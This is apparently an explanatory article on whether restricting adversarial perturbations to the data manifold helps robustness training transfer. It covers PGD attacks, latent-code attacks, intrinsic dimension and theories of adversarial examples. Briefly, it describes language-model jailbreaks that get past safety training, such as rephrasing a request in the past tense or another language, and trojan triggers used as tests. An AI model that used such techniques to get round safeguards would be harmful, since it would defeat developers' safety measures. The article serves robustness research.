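# Does restricting adversarial perturbations to the data manifold make robustness training transfer?

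## What are adversarial training, the data manifold and transfer?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, a search procedure alters each example to make the model fail, and the model then learns from the altered version. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers and later applied it to language models. In the ordinary form, the search may change an image in any direction as long as the change is small, and most directions lead to images that would not occur in real data. An alternative restricts the search to inputs that resemble real data, a set called the data manifold. Researchers hope this teaches the model something more widely useful than resistance to one kind of noise. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the model's internal state directly, whether or not any real input could produce that state.

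### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err without changing the correct answer. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. The network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly when they were unaltered, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack.

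The alteration must leave the correct answer unchanged. If it turns a 5 into a real 6, a model that answers "6" has made no mistake. Nobody can check this by eye for millions of training images, so researchers instead limit the size of the alteration with a budget. The most common one, the L-infinity budget, caps the change to any single pixel but not the number of pixels that change. On MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues allowed 0.3. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs with brightness from 0 to 255, they allowed 8. The budget only approximates "still looks like the same thing", and it fails if it is too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that with more than 0.5 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

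Within the budget, the usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point near the original image and computes, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the model's loss (the number that measures how wrong the model is). It moves every pixel one small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has overshot the budget, and repeats:

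$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sgn function keeps only the sign of each entry. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ pulls the result back to the set of images within the perturbation budget of the original $x$. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01.

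PGD is not proven to find the worst alteration. When it was restarted from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though isolated worse points could still exist. The one-step attack takes less computation but is a poor substitute in training. When large alterations were allowed, networks trained on it learned to resist only that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

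Adversarial training puts the search inside the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The model's parameters are $\theta$. The pair $(x, y)$ is an input with its correct label, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. The perturbation is $\delta$, and $S$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the $\delta$ in $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss low even under the worst $\delta$. In practice, a finite training set replaces $\mathcal{D}$. For each batch of images, PGD perturbs the images, and then training takes one step on $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed batch.

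If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no perturbation in $S$ fools the model on those data, but the objective guarantees nothing outside $S$. The adversarially trained MNIST network kept a robust accuracy (accuracy under a stated attack) of 89.3% against the strongest attack in the test suite at the training budget of 0.3, but its accuracy fell sharply soon after the budget passed that value. On CIFAR10, the 2017 network had a robust accuracy of 45.8%. Its clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture without adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore drew two complaints from early on, that its protection was narrow and that it reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Restricting perturbations to the data manifold amounts to choosing a different $S$.

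These terms need some adjustment for language models, because an open-ended request has no label. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classifier should keep its answer when the input changes slightly, whereas safety training aims for a language model that never produces harmful output, whatever the prompt. The wording of a harmful request can then vary freely, because refusal remains the correct response. Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack makes the model fail.

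Text also cannot be changed by tiny amounts, as a pixel's brightness can. Many methods therefore perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens (words or pieces of words) inside the model. This is called embedding-space adversarial training. A perturbed embedding generally does not correspond to any token.

### The data manifold

According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a set that can be described with far fewer numbers than the thousands that make up each item. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) includes the example of photographs of a single object taken under changing light and from changing camera positions. Every pixel differs from picture to picture, but a few quantities determine them all. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its counterpart in more dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify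 a point on it. For the surface of a ball, that number is two, even though the ball sits in three-dimensional space.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) points out that certain background pixels are constant in images of handwritten characters. A writer can tilt an 8, thicken it or leave off its tail, and the result is still an image that the dataset might have contained. But if a corner pixel is black in every image in the dataset, turning it faintly grey moves the image off the manifold, because no image in the data looks like that. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows the same size of change in the corner pixel as along the pen stroke.

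Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image, has an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, they estimated 7 to 13. If these estimates are roughly right, a small step in a random direction will almost certainly lead off the manifold.

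Nobody has observed the data manifold, however, and estimates of its dimension are less trustworthy than their precision suggests. Pope and colleagues concede that one cannot be sure a dataset resembles a sample from on or near a manifold. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) ran eight estimators on the same 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. Six gave dimensions between about 8 and 15, but one gave 85, even though it had been among the most accurate on simulated data of known dimension. The eighth estimate was so much higher than expected that they quoted a figure from earlier studies instead. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) also notes that the word "manifold" is often abused in machine learning, since nothing guarantees that the low-dimensional set has the properties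 mathematicians require of a manifold.

In practice, researchers train a generative model, a network that learns to produce new images like the ones in its training data, and treat the images it can produce as the manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class of image. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, used StyleGAN, a generator of realistic photographs, and say in a footnote that their "manifold" may not meet the mathematical definition. "On-manifold" in an experiment therefore describes images that the particular generator can produce, and the generator's quality affects every result. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, Stutz and colleagues found that most of their on-manifold examples did not look very realistic.

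### Two meanings of "latent"

A generative model's decoder, $G$, builds an image from a short list of numbers called the latent code, $z$. To perturb an image along the manifold, one changes its code by a small amount $\lambda$ and decodes the result. The classifier under attack then receives the image $G(z+\lambda)$. Because this image comes from the decoder, it is plausible for any $\lambda$ within the budget, although the decoder's quality limits how plausible it can be.

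"Latent" can also refer to the activations, or hidden state, of the model being trained. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) split a network into a first part $f$, which turns the input into activations $f(x)$, and a second part $g$, which turns activations into an output. Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations, so that the second part computes $g(f(x)+\delta)$. No decoder turns the perturbed activations back into a picture or sentence that one could inspect, and there may be no input that produces them. Casper and colleagues note in a footnote that the mapping from one layer to the next is not typically surjective, so some states of the later layer have no input that would produce them. They consider this an advantage, because a search that includes states known inputs can't reach might trigger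 failures that developers would never find by trying inputs.

Steering perturbs a language model's activations by adding a fixed vector to change its behaviour. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces the steered activations. Intuitively, a model with a limited context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so the reachable activations, those that some prompt produces, are scattered points in a continuous space. There is no reason to expect a shifted point to land on another of them. The proof also covers the steering vectors people use in practice, which they compute from the model's own activations.

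This fact is weaker than it sounds, because the counting argument applies equally to a random perturbation far too small to change a single word of output. Requiring an exact match is too strict, and it is more useful to ask whether a perturbed activation lies close to a reachable one. In tests on three small models, Mishra and colleagues found that steered activations were far from any that a token-by-token search could reproduce, but they leave a general account of closeness to future work.

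Compared with ordinary adversarial training, perturbing a latent code thus narrows the search to inputs typical of a generator's output, while perturbing activations widens it to states that perhaps no input can cause. Much confusion about whether manifold restrictions help comes from treating these two methods as one, and their similar names make that mistake easy. Lin and colleagues describe on-manifold training as adversarial training "in the latent space" of images, while *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) had already used "latent adversarial training" for perturbing the hidden layers of image classifiers. A gain from on-manifold training is not evidence that perturbing activations helps, unless a separate argument connects the two.

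### Three senses of transfer

Training transfers when it improves performance on something it didn't include. Papers on adversarial training apply this idea to at least three different things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest kind of transfer is to clean test data. A model trained on altered images is tested on unaltered images it has never seen, and clean accuracy measures how well it does.

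Then there is transfer to attacks that the training did not use. A classifier that trained against PGD with an L-infinity budget may face synthetic fog and snow, as in the tests of Lin and colleagues, or the 18 held-out image attacks that Casper and colleagues ran. The result is a robust accuracy for each attack, and any verdict depends on which attacks made the list. (A "transfer attack", confusingly, is something else: an adversarial example that someone builds against one model and then uses on another.)

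Safety researchers mostly care about the third sense, transfer to failures that a model meets in use. Casper and colleagues want models to withstand differences between development and deployment that nobody can specify beforehand. They state that they are not worried about an attacker with access to the activations. Hu and colleagues note, for example, that a language model may refuse a machine-optimised attack string but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language.

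Their diagnosis starts from the min-max objective, which averages over the whole data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ (they call this the population robust risk), whereas training can only average over the available examples (the empirical robust risk). Even if the search around each training prompt were perfect, a prompt phrased quite differently would lie outside every neighbourhood searched. Such prompts are ordinary language, so if text has a manifold, they are on it. This is a large part of the appeal of training on the manifold.

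Transfer to failures in use is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can build a test set of unforeseen failures. Researchers use substitutes instead. Some plant trojans, which are behaviours set off by a particular trigger, and check whether training without the trigger removes them. Others test the model on known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) that were left out of training. Both are, strictly speaking, held-out attacks, so researchers still have to judge how well a good score on them predicts behaviour in deployment.

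Whether restricting perturbations to the data manifold makes robustness training transfer is therefore three separate questions. First, is a classifier trained on on-manifold adversarial examples more accurate on unaltered test images than one trained with ordinary adversarial training, or with none? Second, does it withstand attacks it did not train on, including ordinary small off-manifold perturbations? Third, does it fail less often on the inputs that users and attackers actually send? The same questions apply to latent adversarial training, where perturbations start out unrestricted. There, we would want to know what a model gains or loses in each respect if training restricts the perturbations to activations that real text can produce.

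## How are on-manifold adversarial examples made, and do ordinary ones leave the manifold?

An on-manifold attack has to change one plausible image into another while staying on the data manifold. The usual method is to change the image's latent code in a generator. If this method fails, a classifier trained on the results learns from unrealistic or mislabeled images.

### The latent-code attack

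Stutz and colleagues pair the decoder $G$ with an encoder $E$, which compresses an image into its latent code, in their case ten numbers. To attack an image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Encode the image to get its code, $z = E(x)$.
2. Add a perturbation $\lambda$ to the code, starting from a random point within the budget, and decode the sum into an image $G(z+\lambda)$.
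3. Give that image to the classifier and compute how its loss would change with each of the ten numbers in $\lambda$. This gradient runs back through the classifier and then through the decoder.
4. Adjust $\lambda$ to raise the loss, keep it within the budget, and repeat until the classifier changes its answer or 40 rounds have passed.

In symbols, the attack looks for

$$\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta,\; G(E(x)+\lambda),\; y\big)$$

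where $\eta$ is the most that any coordinate of the code may change. Stutz and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.3. They also kept every coordinate of the perturbed code between −2 and 2, to match the range of codes the generator was built around. This is essentially the PGD search from ordinary adversarial training, applied to ten latent numbers where PGD would change hundreds of pixels.

The resulting changes look quite different from pixel noise. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, one attack removed the collar of a pullover. On-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and they usually changed the image more.

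### Keeping the label

A small latent budget protects the label less well than a small pixel budget, because a path along the manifold can lead from a real 5 to a real 6. Stutz and colleagues therefore put the condition that the label must survive into the definition itself. A perturbed image $\tilde{x}$ is an on-manifold adversarial example for label $y$ only if

$$\hat{y}(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other label } y'$$

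Here $\hat{y}(\tilde{x})$ is the classifier's answer, and $p$ is the true probability of each label given the image. The classifier must be wrong, and the original label must still be the most probable.

They illustrate the condition with a toy problem. Suppose every member of class A is the number 0 and every member of class B is the number 0.1. Any classifier that separates the two classes will change its prediction if we add 0.1 to a member of A. The new prediction is correct because the input is now a real member of B.

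Nobody can compute $p$ for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained one generator per class. An attack on a 5 then uses a decoder trained only on 5s. They also tried a single generator for all classes, but even with $\eta$ reduced to 0.1, its examples sometimes crossed into another class, and training on them slightly reduced accuracy. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) avoids training many networks by using one generator that also takes the label as input.

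Neither approach quite satisfies the definition. A generator for 5s makes the image plausible as a 5, but the definition requires 5 to be more probable than 6. Some people write 5s that look more like 6s, and a generator trained on their handwriting can produce them too. An attack searches for images that the classifier labels as something other than 5, so it will tend to find these ambiguous ones.

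### Other ways to stay on the manifold

An attack needs no generator when people already know which changes preserve the label. Stutz and colleagues search over six numbers that shift, shear, scale and rotate an image. In their synthetic dataset, FONTS, these transformations move along the manifold by construction, because the dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly transformed in the same ways. On real handwriting, the transformations reach only part of the manifold, since no rotation gives an 8 a different tail. They can also change the label, because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. The perturbation budget has no natural unit, since it has to weigh a rotation against a sideways shift.

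Another method perturbs pixels directly but limits the direction of the perturbation. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, encode an image, nudge each latent coordinate in turn, and decode every result. The differences between the decoded images span a flat approximation to the manifold around that image. At each PGD step, they project the gradient onto this approximation for an on-manifold attack, or subtract that projection from the gradient for an off-manifold attack. This has the advantage that both attacks' budgets are in the same units as an ordinary attack's.

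However, a flat piece matches a curved surface only nearby, and it is in the right place only if the decoder reproduces the image well. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance between image and reconstruction of 7.88 on CIFAR10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while their on-manifold attacks moved images by only 1.87 and 0.85. The mean squared errors they report imply smaller reconstruction gaps, but on ImageNet the gap would still exceed the perturbation. So the flat piece describes the manifold at a point some distance from the attacked image. Lin and colleagues avoided this mismatch by building a dataset, OM-ImageNet, from images their generator can produce.

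Xiao and colleagues approximate the manifold with a flat subspace, which requires no generator. They take the training images of one class and compute the directions in which those images vary most, the top eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. The attack can combine only those directions, within an ordinary L2 budget, which limits the straight-line length of the perturbation. This method is simple and comparable with other attacks, but 500 directions on CIFAR10 span a far larger set than the images occupy, and most points in that set would not look like photographs.

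Recent attacks use large pretrained image models. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image system. The method encodes a photograph, adjusts its code for 150 steps to raise a classifier's loss, and decodes it. Encoding and decoding a photograph without changing the code counted as a successful attack 10.2% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the full method, so reconstruction error can account for some of the success even with a large pretrained model.

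The images did not pass as real ones either. In a small test, eight people judged 91.5% of clean photographs to be originals, but only 19.0% of the images from this attack and 19.2% of those from a conventional pixel attack. One likely reason is that the attack uses the autoencoder, which only compresses images, and not the diffusion model, which learned which codes make plausible pictures.

Attacks that do run the diffusion model can also produce unrealistic images. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 people rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The study tested six attacks, three of them based on diffusion models, and people could distinguish the results of all six from real photographs. One of the diffusion attacks, ACA, is explicitly on-manifold, since it maps an image onto a low-dimensional manifold in the model's latent space and perturbs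 it along that manifold. Its images averaged −1.16, against +0.72 for the real photographs shown alongside them, and were often new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained classifier, which may have forced larger changes than usual.

These ratings measure realism, but a person can notice an edit and still recognise the object. Fazlija and colleagues separately require human annotators to give the altered image the same label as the original. This replaces the unknown $p$ with something researchers can measure, although they have to pay the annotators. *VENOM* (2025) generates adversarial images from random noise and a text prompt, so there is no original photograph to measure a distance from, and the label depends on whether the generator drew what the prompt described.

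It is hard to set a perturbation budget for any method that perturbs a latent code. Shaar and colleagues point out that clipping a latent code doesn't limit pixel changes in any principled way, so they decode first and penalise changes of more than 16 brightness levels out of 255. Xiao and colleagues instead chose latent budgets by the quality of the generated images, settling on 1 for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR10 and 0.02 for ImageNet. On CIFAR10, their latent attack cut a normally trained network's accuracy from 91.8% to 3.4%, while PGD on the pixels cut it to 5.4%. They conclude that the on-manifold attack is stronger. But a slightly smaller latent budget might have reversed the order, and the method provides no way to determine which budget would be fair.

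### How far ordinary adversarial examples are from the manifold

Stutz and colleagues measured how far ordinary adversarial examples lie from the manifold. On FONTS, they could do this almost exactly. They kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the shift, shear, scale and rotation that produced the image closest to the adversarial one. That closest image was nearly always the original, so the distance to the manifold was about the length of the perturbation. The perturbation therefore pointed almost straight off the manifold.

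EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, has no known manifold, so they approximated it locally. For each adversarial example, they used the flat space through the original image and the adversarial example's 50 nearest neighbours. Ordinary adversarial examples again lay clearly further from this space than on-manifold ones.

They also have an argument for why this should happen. Suppose a well-trained classifier has almost the same low loss everywhere on the manifold near $x$. Moving a tiny distance along the manifold then leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in any direction along it:

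$$\langle \nabla L(x),\, v \rangle = 0 \quad \text{for every direction } v \text{ tangent to the manifold at } x$$

The gradient must therefore be orthogonal to the manifold, so an attack that follows it will leave the manifold. The argument is sound where its assumption holds, but the assumption rules out on-manifold adversarial examples, because the loss has to rise near any image that has one. L-infinity attacks also follow only the signs of the gradient's components, and the vector of these signs need not be orthogonal to the manifold even when the gradient is.

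*GeoDetect* (2026) reports a related pattern in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. The vectors of attacked images had more energy in directions that clean images rarely use. This finding is about the model's internal representation, not the images themselves.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues used these observations to propose how training produces adversarial examples. They picture the real images as a flat sheet at mid-height in a room, with photographs of cats and of guacamole scattered across it. In their simulations, the decision boundary between the two classes was a second sheet, lying almost flat against the first, with dimples that took it just below the cats and just above the guacamole. One would have expected a vertical wall separating the two clusters.

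The decision boundary forms in two phases during training. First it moves close to the image manifold ("clinging"), and then it bends gently around the training examples ("dimpling"). The network uses the direction perpendicular to the manifold because no real images lie off the manifold. Its confidence changes steeply in that direction, so shallow dimples are enough to classify the training examples. A tiny perpendicular step can then move a cat image into the region that the network labels guacamole. The step looks like noise because it is perpendicular to any direction that would make the cat look like guacamole. In this model, adversarial training mostly makes the dimples deeper.

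The two phases are easy to see when the inputs have two or three dimensions. The evidence from CIFAR10 is less direct. The average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, but it was already small at the start.

Shamir and colleagues then applied their projection method to real image classifiers. They compared the length of each ordinary perturbation with the length of its on-manifold part, and how far on-manifold and off-manifold attacks had to move an image to change its classification.

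| Dataset | Perturbation length ÷ length of its on-manifold part | The same ratio for a random direction | On-manifold attack distance ÷ ordinary distance | Off-manifold attack distance ÷ ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.70 | 1.02 |

The last two columns look like strong support for the model. An attack that has to leave the manifold moves the input hardly any further than an unrestricted attack does, while one that has to stay on the manifold moves it about four to six times as far.

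Comparison with random directions weakens this reading a good deal. With $n$ pixel values and a manifold of $k$ dimensions, a random vector is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long as its on-manifold part, because so few directions lie along the manifold. On MNIST and ImageNet, the adversarial perturbations were less perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors would be. They were more perpendicular only on CIFAR10, and only slightly.

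The attack distances are not independent evidence either. If the classifier is close to linear over such short distances, as Shamir and colleagues assume, an attack limited to some directions must move further by a factor equal to the length of the whole gradient divided by the length of its part in those directions. The first column gives this ratio, and the on-manifold distances match it closely. For a classifier with randomly oriented gradients, the on-manifold distances would therefore be roughly five to seven times the ordinary ones.

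The same arithmetic applies to the distances that Stutz and colleagues measured. Their approximation of the EMNIST manifold has at most 50 dimensions in a 784-dimensional pixel space, so a random perturbation would move an image off the manifold by about 97% of the perturbation's length. Ordinary adversarial examples do leave the manifold, but nearly any other perturbation would too, so the measurements give little support to the further claim that networks are especially sensitive in the directions that lead off it.

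Xiao and colleagues come closer to testing that claim, because they gave both attacks the same number of directions. A normally trained CIFAR10 network kept 12% accuracy when the attack could use the 500 directions in which the training images varied most, and 22% when it could use the 500 in which they varied least. The network was therefore more vulnerable in the directions where images varied most. This fits with the table above if off-manifold attacks do well mainly because they combine thousands of directions, each contributing a little.

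### Why the nearest errors are so close

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a newer account of why leaving the manifold leads to errors so quickly. They study the region of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat", and sample it by adjusting random noise until the network is more than 90% confident. For a standard CIFAR10 classifier, this region extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real images of one class had a dimension of roughly 10 to 20, depending on the estimator. A region that fills nearly the whole space is close to every point in it, so the "cat" region is close to every photograph of a dog.

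Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, which were also further from random starting points. These two measurements are probably not independent. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still mostly noise and will have nearly the same dimension as noise. The correlation is informative, but it does not establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, compared with 3,060 for the standard network by the same measure.

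### Errors on the manifold itself

With real images, it is hard to prove that an error is on the manifold, because every test depends on an approximation of the manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this difficulty by using synthetic data. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere a point belongs to. After each PGD step, the attack rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, so every point it visits is a possible data point and the true label cannot change.

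They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points, but the attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. So adversarial examples can exist on the manifold even when a classifier has no measurable test error.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, on this problem, any classifier with a given accuracy must have errors nearby:

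$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here $d(E)$ is the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error, $p$ is the accuracy on that sphere, $n$ is the number of dimensions, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Errors are farthest from most points when they all sit in one cap around a pole. But in high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap that covers even 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10.

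Much of this may not carry over to images. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface with only one direction leading off it, while photographs seem to have a few dozen dimensions within many thousands. With $n$ near 30, the formula gives a perturbation of about 0.42, which is not small on a sphere of radius 1. When Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also says the result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

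### Perturbations that predict labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to "non-robust features". These are patterns in real data that predict the label well, but people cannot interpret them and small perturbations can reverse them. On this account, ordinary perturbations are not meaningless noise.

Shamir and colleagues describe the key experiment in a simplified form with two classes. A network is trained on images of cats and guacamole, and every training image is then perturbed until the network gives the opposite answer. A second network trains only on the perturbed images, each labelled with that wrong answer, so to a person every image looks mislabelled. Yet on unperturbed test images, the second network calls a large share of the cats "cat". It can only have learned this from the perturbations,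 so they must contain something that also distinguishes real cats from real guacamole.

Shamir and colleagues also have a geometric explanation for this. The perturbations move all the cat images down through the first network's boundary and all the guacamole images up through it. The second network's boundary stays close to these displaced images, with dimples that fit the wrong labels. The two displacements cancel, so the second boundary ends up close to the first. The explanation is ingenious, but they support it with a diagram, not a measurement. They also acknowledge that their model does not explain why an adversarial example for one network so often fools another. Non-robust features explain this more easily, because two networks that learn from the same data pick up the same predictive patterns.

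The two accounts conflict much less if we distinguish where a perturbed image ends up from what the perturbation contains. If images of cats and guacamole lie on two parallel sheets a small distance apart, the direction from one sheet to the other is perpendicular to both, so a small step that way takes a cat image off the manifold. That direction also predicts the label perfectly. A photograph of a cat with a faint guacamole-like texture could be an example, since no real photograph combines the two, but the texture does occur in real photographs of guacamole. Shamir and colleagues themselves call the accounts complementary and associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features.

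*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that occur together with the ones people recognise, so these features may be less alien than the perturbations look. Researchers disagree about how useful such features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes testing whether a model can learn good general representations from them alone, which is a stricter test than predicting labels.

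The features account may not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of trained weights. In adversarial training, learning to resist a bug should not reduce a classifier's accuracy on real images, whereas learning to ignore a non-robust feature means giving up a pattern that helped it classify those images. Examples of both kinds can lie off the manifold, so we can't tell them apart by their distance from it.

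## Does training on on-manifold examples improve accuracy on ordinary data?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold robustness "is essentially generalization". If a classifier gets a plausible image wrong, it has made an ordinary test error on an image that happened not to be in the test set. Training on such images should then raise clean accuracy, whereas ordinary adversarial training usually lowers it.

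In experiments, classifiers trained on more images had lower test error, and on-manifold attacks succeeded against them less often. This correlation was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, and it held for several architectures and attacks. But both improvements came from the extra data, so the correlation does not establish that training for on-manifold robustness would improve accuracy.

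### Why training on the worst errors might not lower the average

Clean accuracy is an average, in which common images count for a lot and rare ones for little. On-manifold training looks for the worst image near each training image, however rarely such an image would occur. If the generator reproduces every image perfectly, the two kinds of error are related by

$$\Pr\big[\hat{y}(x)\neq y\big] \;\le\; \Pr\big[\hat{y}(G(E(x)+\lambda))\neq y \;\text{ for some } \|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta\big]$$

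The left side is the test error. The right side is the share of images with at least one error within the latent budget, and it can't be smaller, because $\lambda = 0$ is always within the budget. A classifier with no on-manifold errors would therefore have no test errors.

Real classifiers still make some on-manifold errors, and reducing the share of test images that have an error nearby can increase the share that are misclassified. Suppose one classifier gets 2% of test images wrong and has an error near 40% of them, while another gets 3% wrong and has an error near 20%. On-manifold training favours the second classifier, which is less accurate. In an extreme case, the network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on concentric spheres made no errors on 20 million test points, so removing the errors that their search found could not have measurably improved its test accuracy.

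The better argument for on-manifold training is that it helps when data are scarce. A network that trains on 250 images will soon classify all of them correctly and have little left to learn, but a search along the manifold can still find plausible images that it gets wrong. With plenty of real images, the network sees most of the common variations anyway.

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, worked out a simple case in which hard examples do lower the average error. The data points come from a normal distribution in many dimensions, and a flat boundary determines their labels. A linear classifier then trains only on the points $x$ that satisfy

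$$|x^\top w_s| \le \xi$$

where $w_s$ is a provisional guess at the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and $\xi$ is a cutoff. A small $\xi$ keeps only the points closest to the guessed boundary. Their formula for the test error predicts that the classifier needs fewer training points if it keeps only the harder ones, but that accuracy falls if the cutoff is too strict. The labels in this model are always correct, however, which an on-manifold search on real images cannot guarantee.

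### The training experiments

Stutz and colleagues tested the idea with small convolutional networks and training sets of 250 to 40,000 images. For each size, they trained five networks from different random starting weights and averaged the results. Adversarial training used equal parts clean and adversarial images.

On FONTS, where the manifold is known exactly, on-manifold training reduced test error substantially, especially with few training images. The benefit remained when a learned generator replaced the known manifold. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. On CelebA, the task was to classify faces as male or female, and the generator's images were often unrealistic.

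Stutz and colleagues attribute the missing gain to the generators, and a further experiment supports this. When they searched for adversarial shifts, shears, scalings and rotations of the real images, without a generator, the gain returned on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Training on these images worked better than training on random transformations of the same kinds. Lin and colleagues also found that adding on-manifold examples to training raised clean accuracy on OM-ImageNet, where the generator fits the data by construction.

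Random changes to the latent code did not help either, so extra plausible images cannot explain the gain by themselves. Stopping the search at the first error gave about the same accuracy as running all 40 steps. This eases the worry about training on the worst case, since the benefit seems to come from finding images that the classifier gets wrong, even if they are not extreme.

Some of the gain also came from outside knowledge, because whoever chooses the transformations has to know that a tilted letter is still the same letter. The learned generators may have added information too. Stutz and colleagues describe one set of generators per dataset and don't mention retraining them for the smaller training sets, so a classifier trained on 250 images may have benefited from a generator trained on many more.

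On FONTS, ordinary adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues say this is because the network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns as well as the letters. They say the noise might instead help on an easy dataset such as EMNIST by preventing overfitting.

### AdvProp: accuracy gains from off-manifold examples

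Training on off-manifold examples can improve accuracy on ordinary data, not only robustness. The main example is AdvProp, a training method from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* by Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019). It uses ordinary PGD perturbations of the pixels and raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs.

AdvProp changes the batch normalisation layers that many image classifiers contain. Such a layer rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. If a batch mixes clean and adversarial images, whose features differ, the mean and variance describe neither kind well. AdvProp therefore keeps two versions of every normalisation layer, and each training step runs as follows:

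1. PGD attacks a clean batch, with the network using its auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. The clean images pass through the network with the main normalisation layers, and the adversarial images pass through with the auxiliary ones.
3. Training adds the two losses and updates the network's weights, which both kinds of image share everywhere else.

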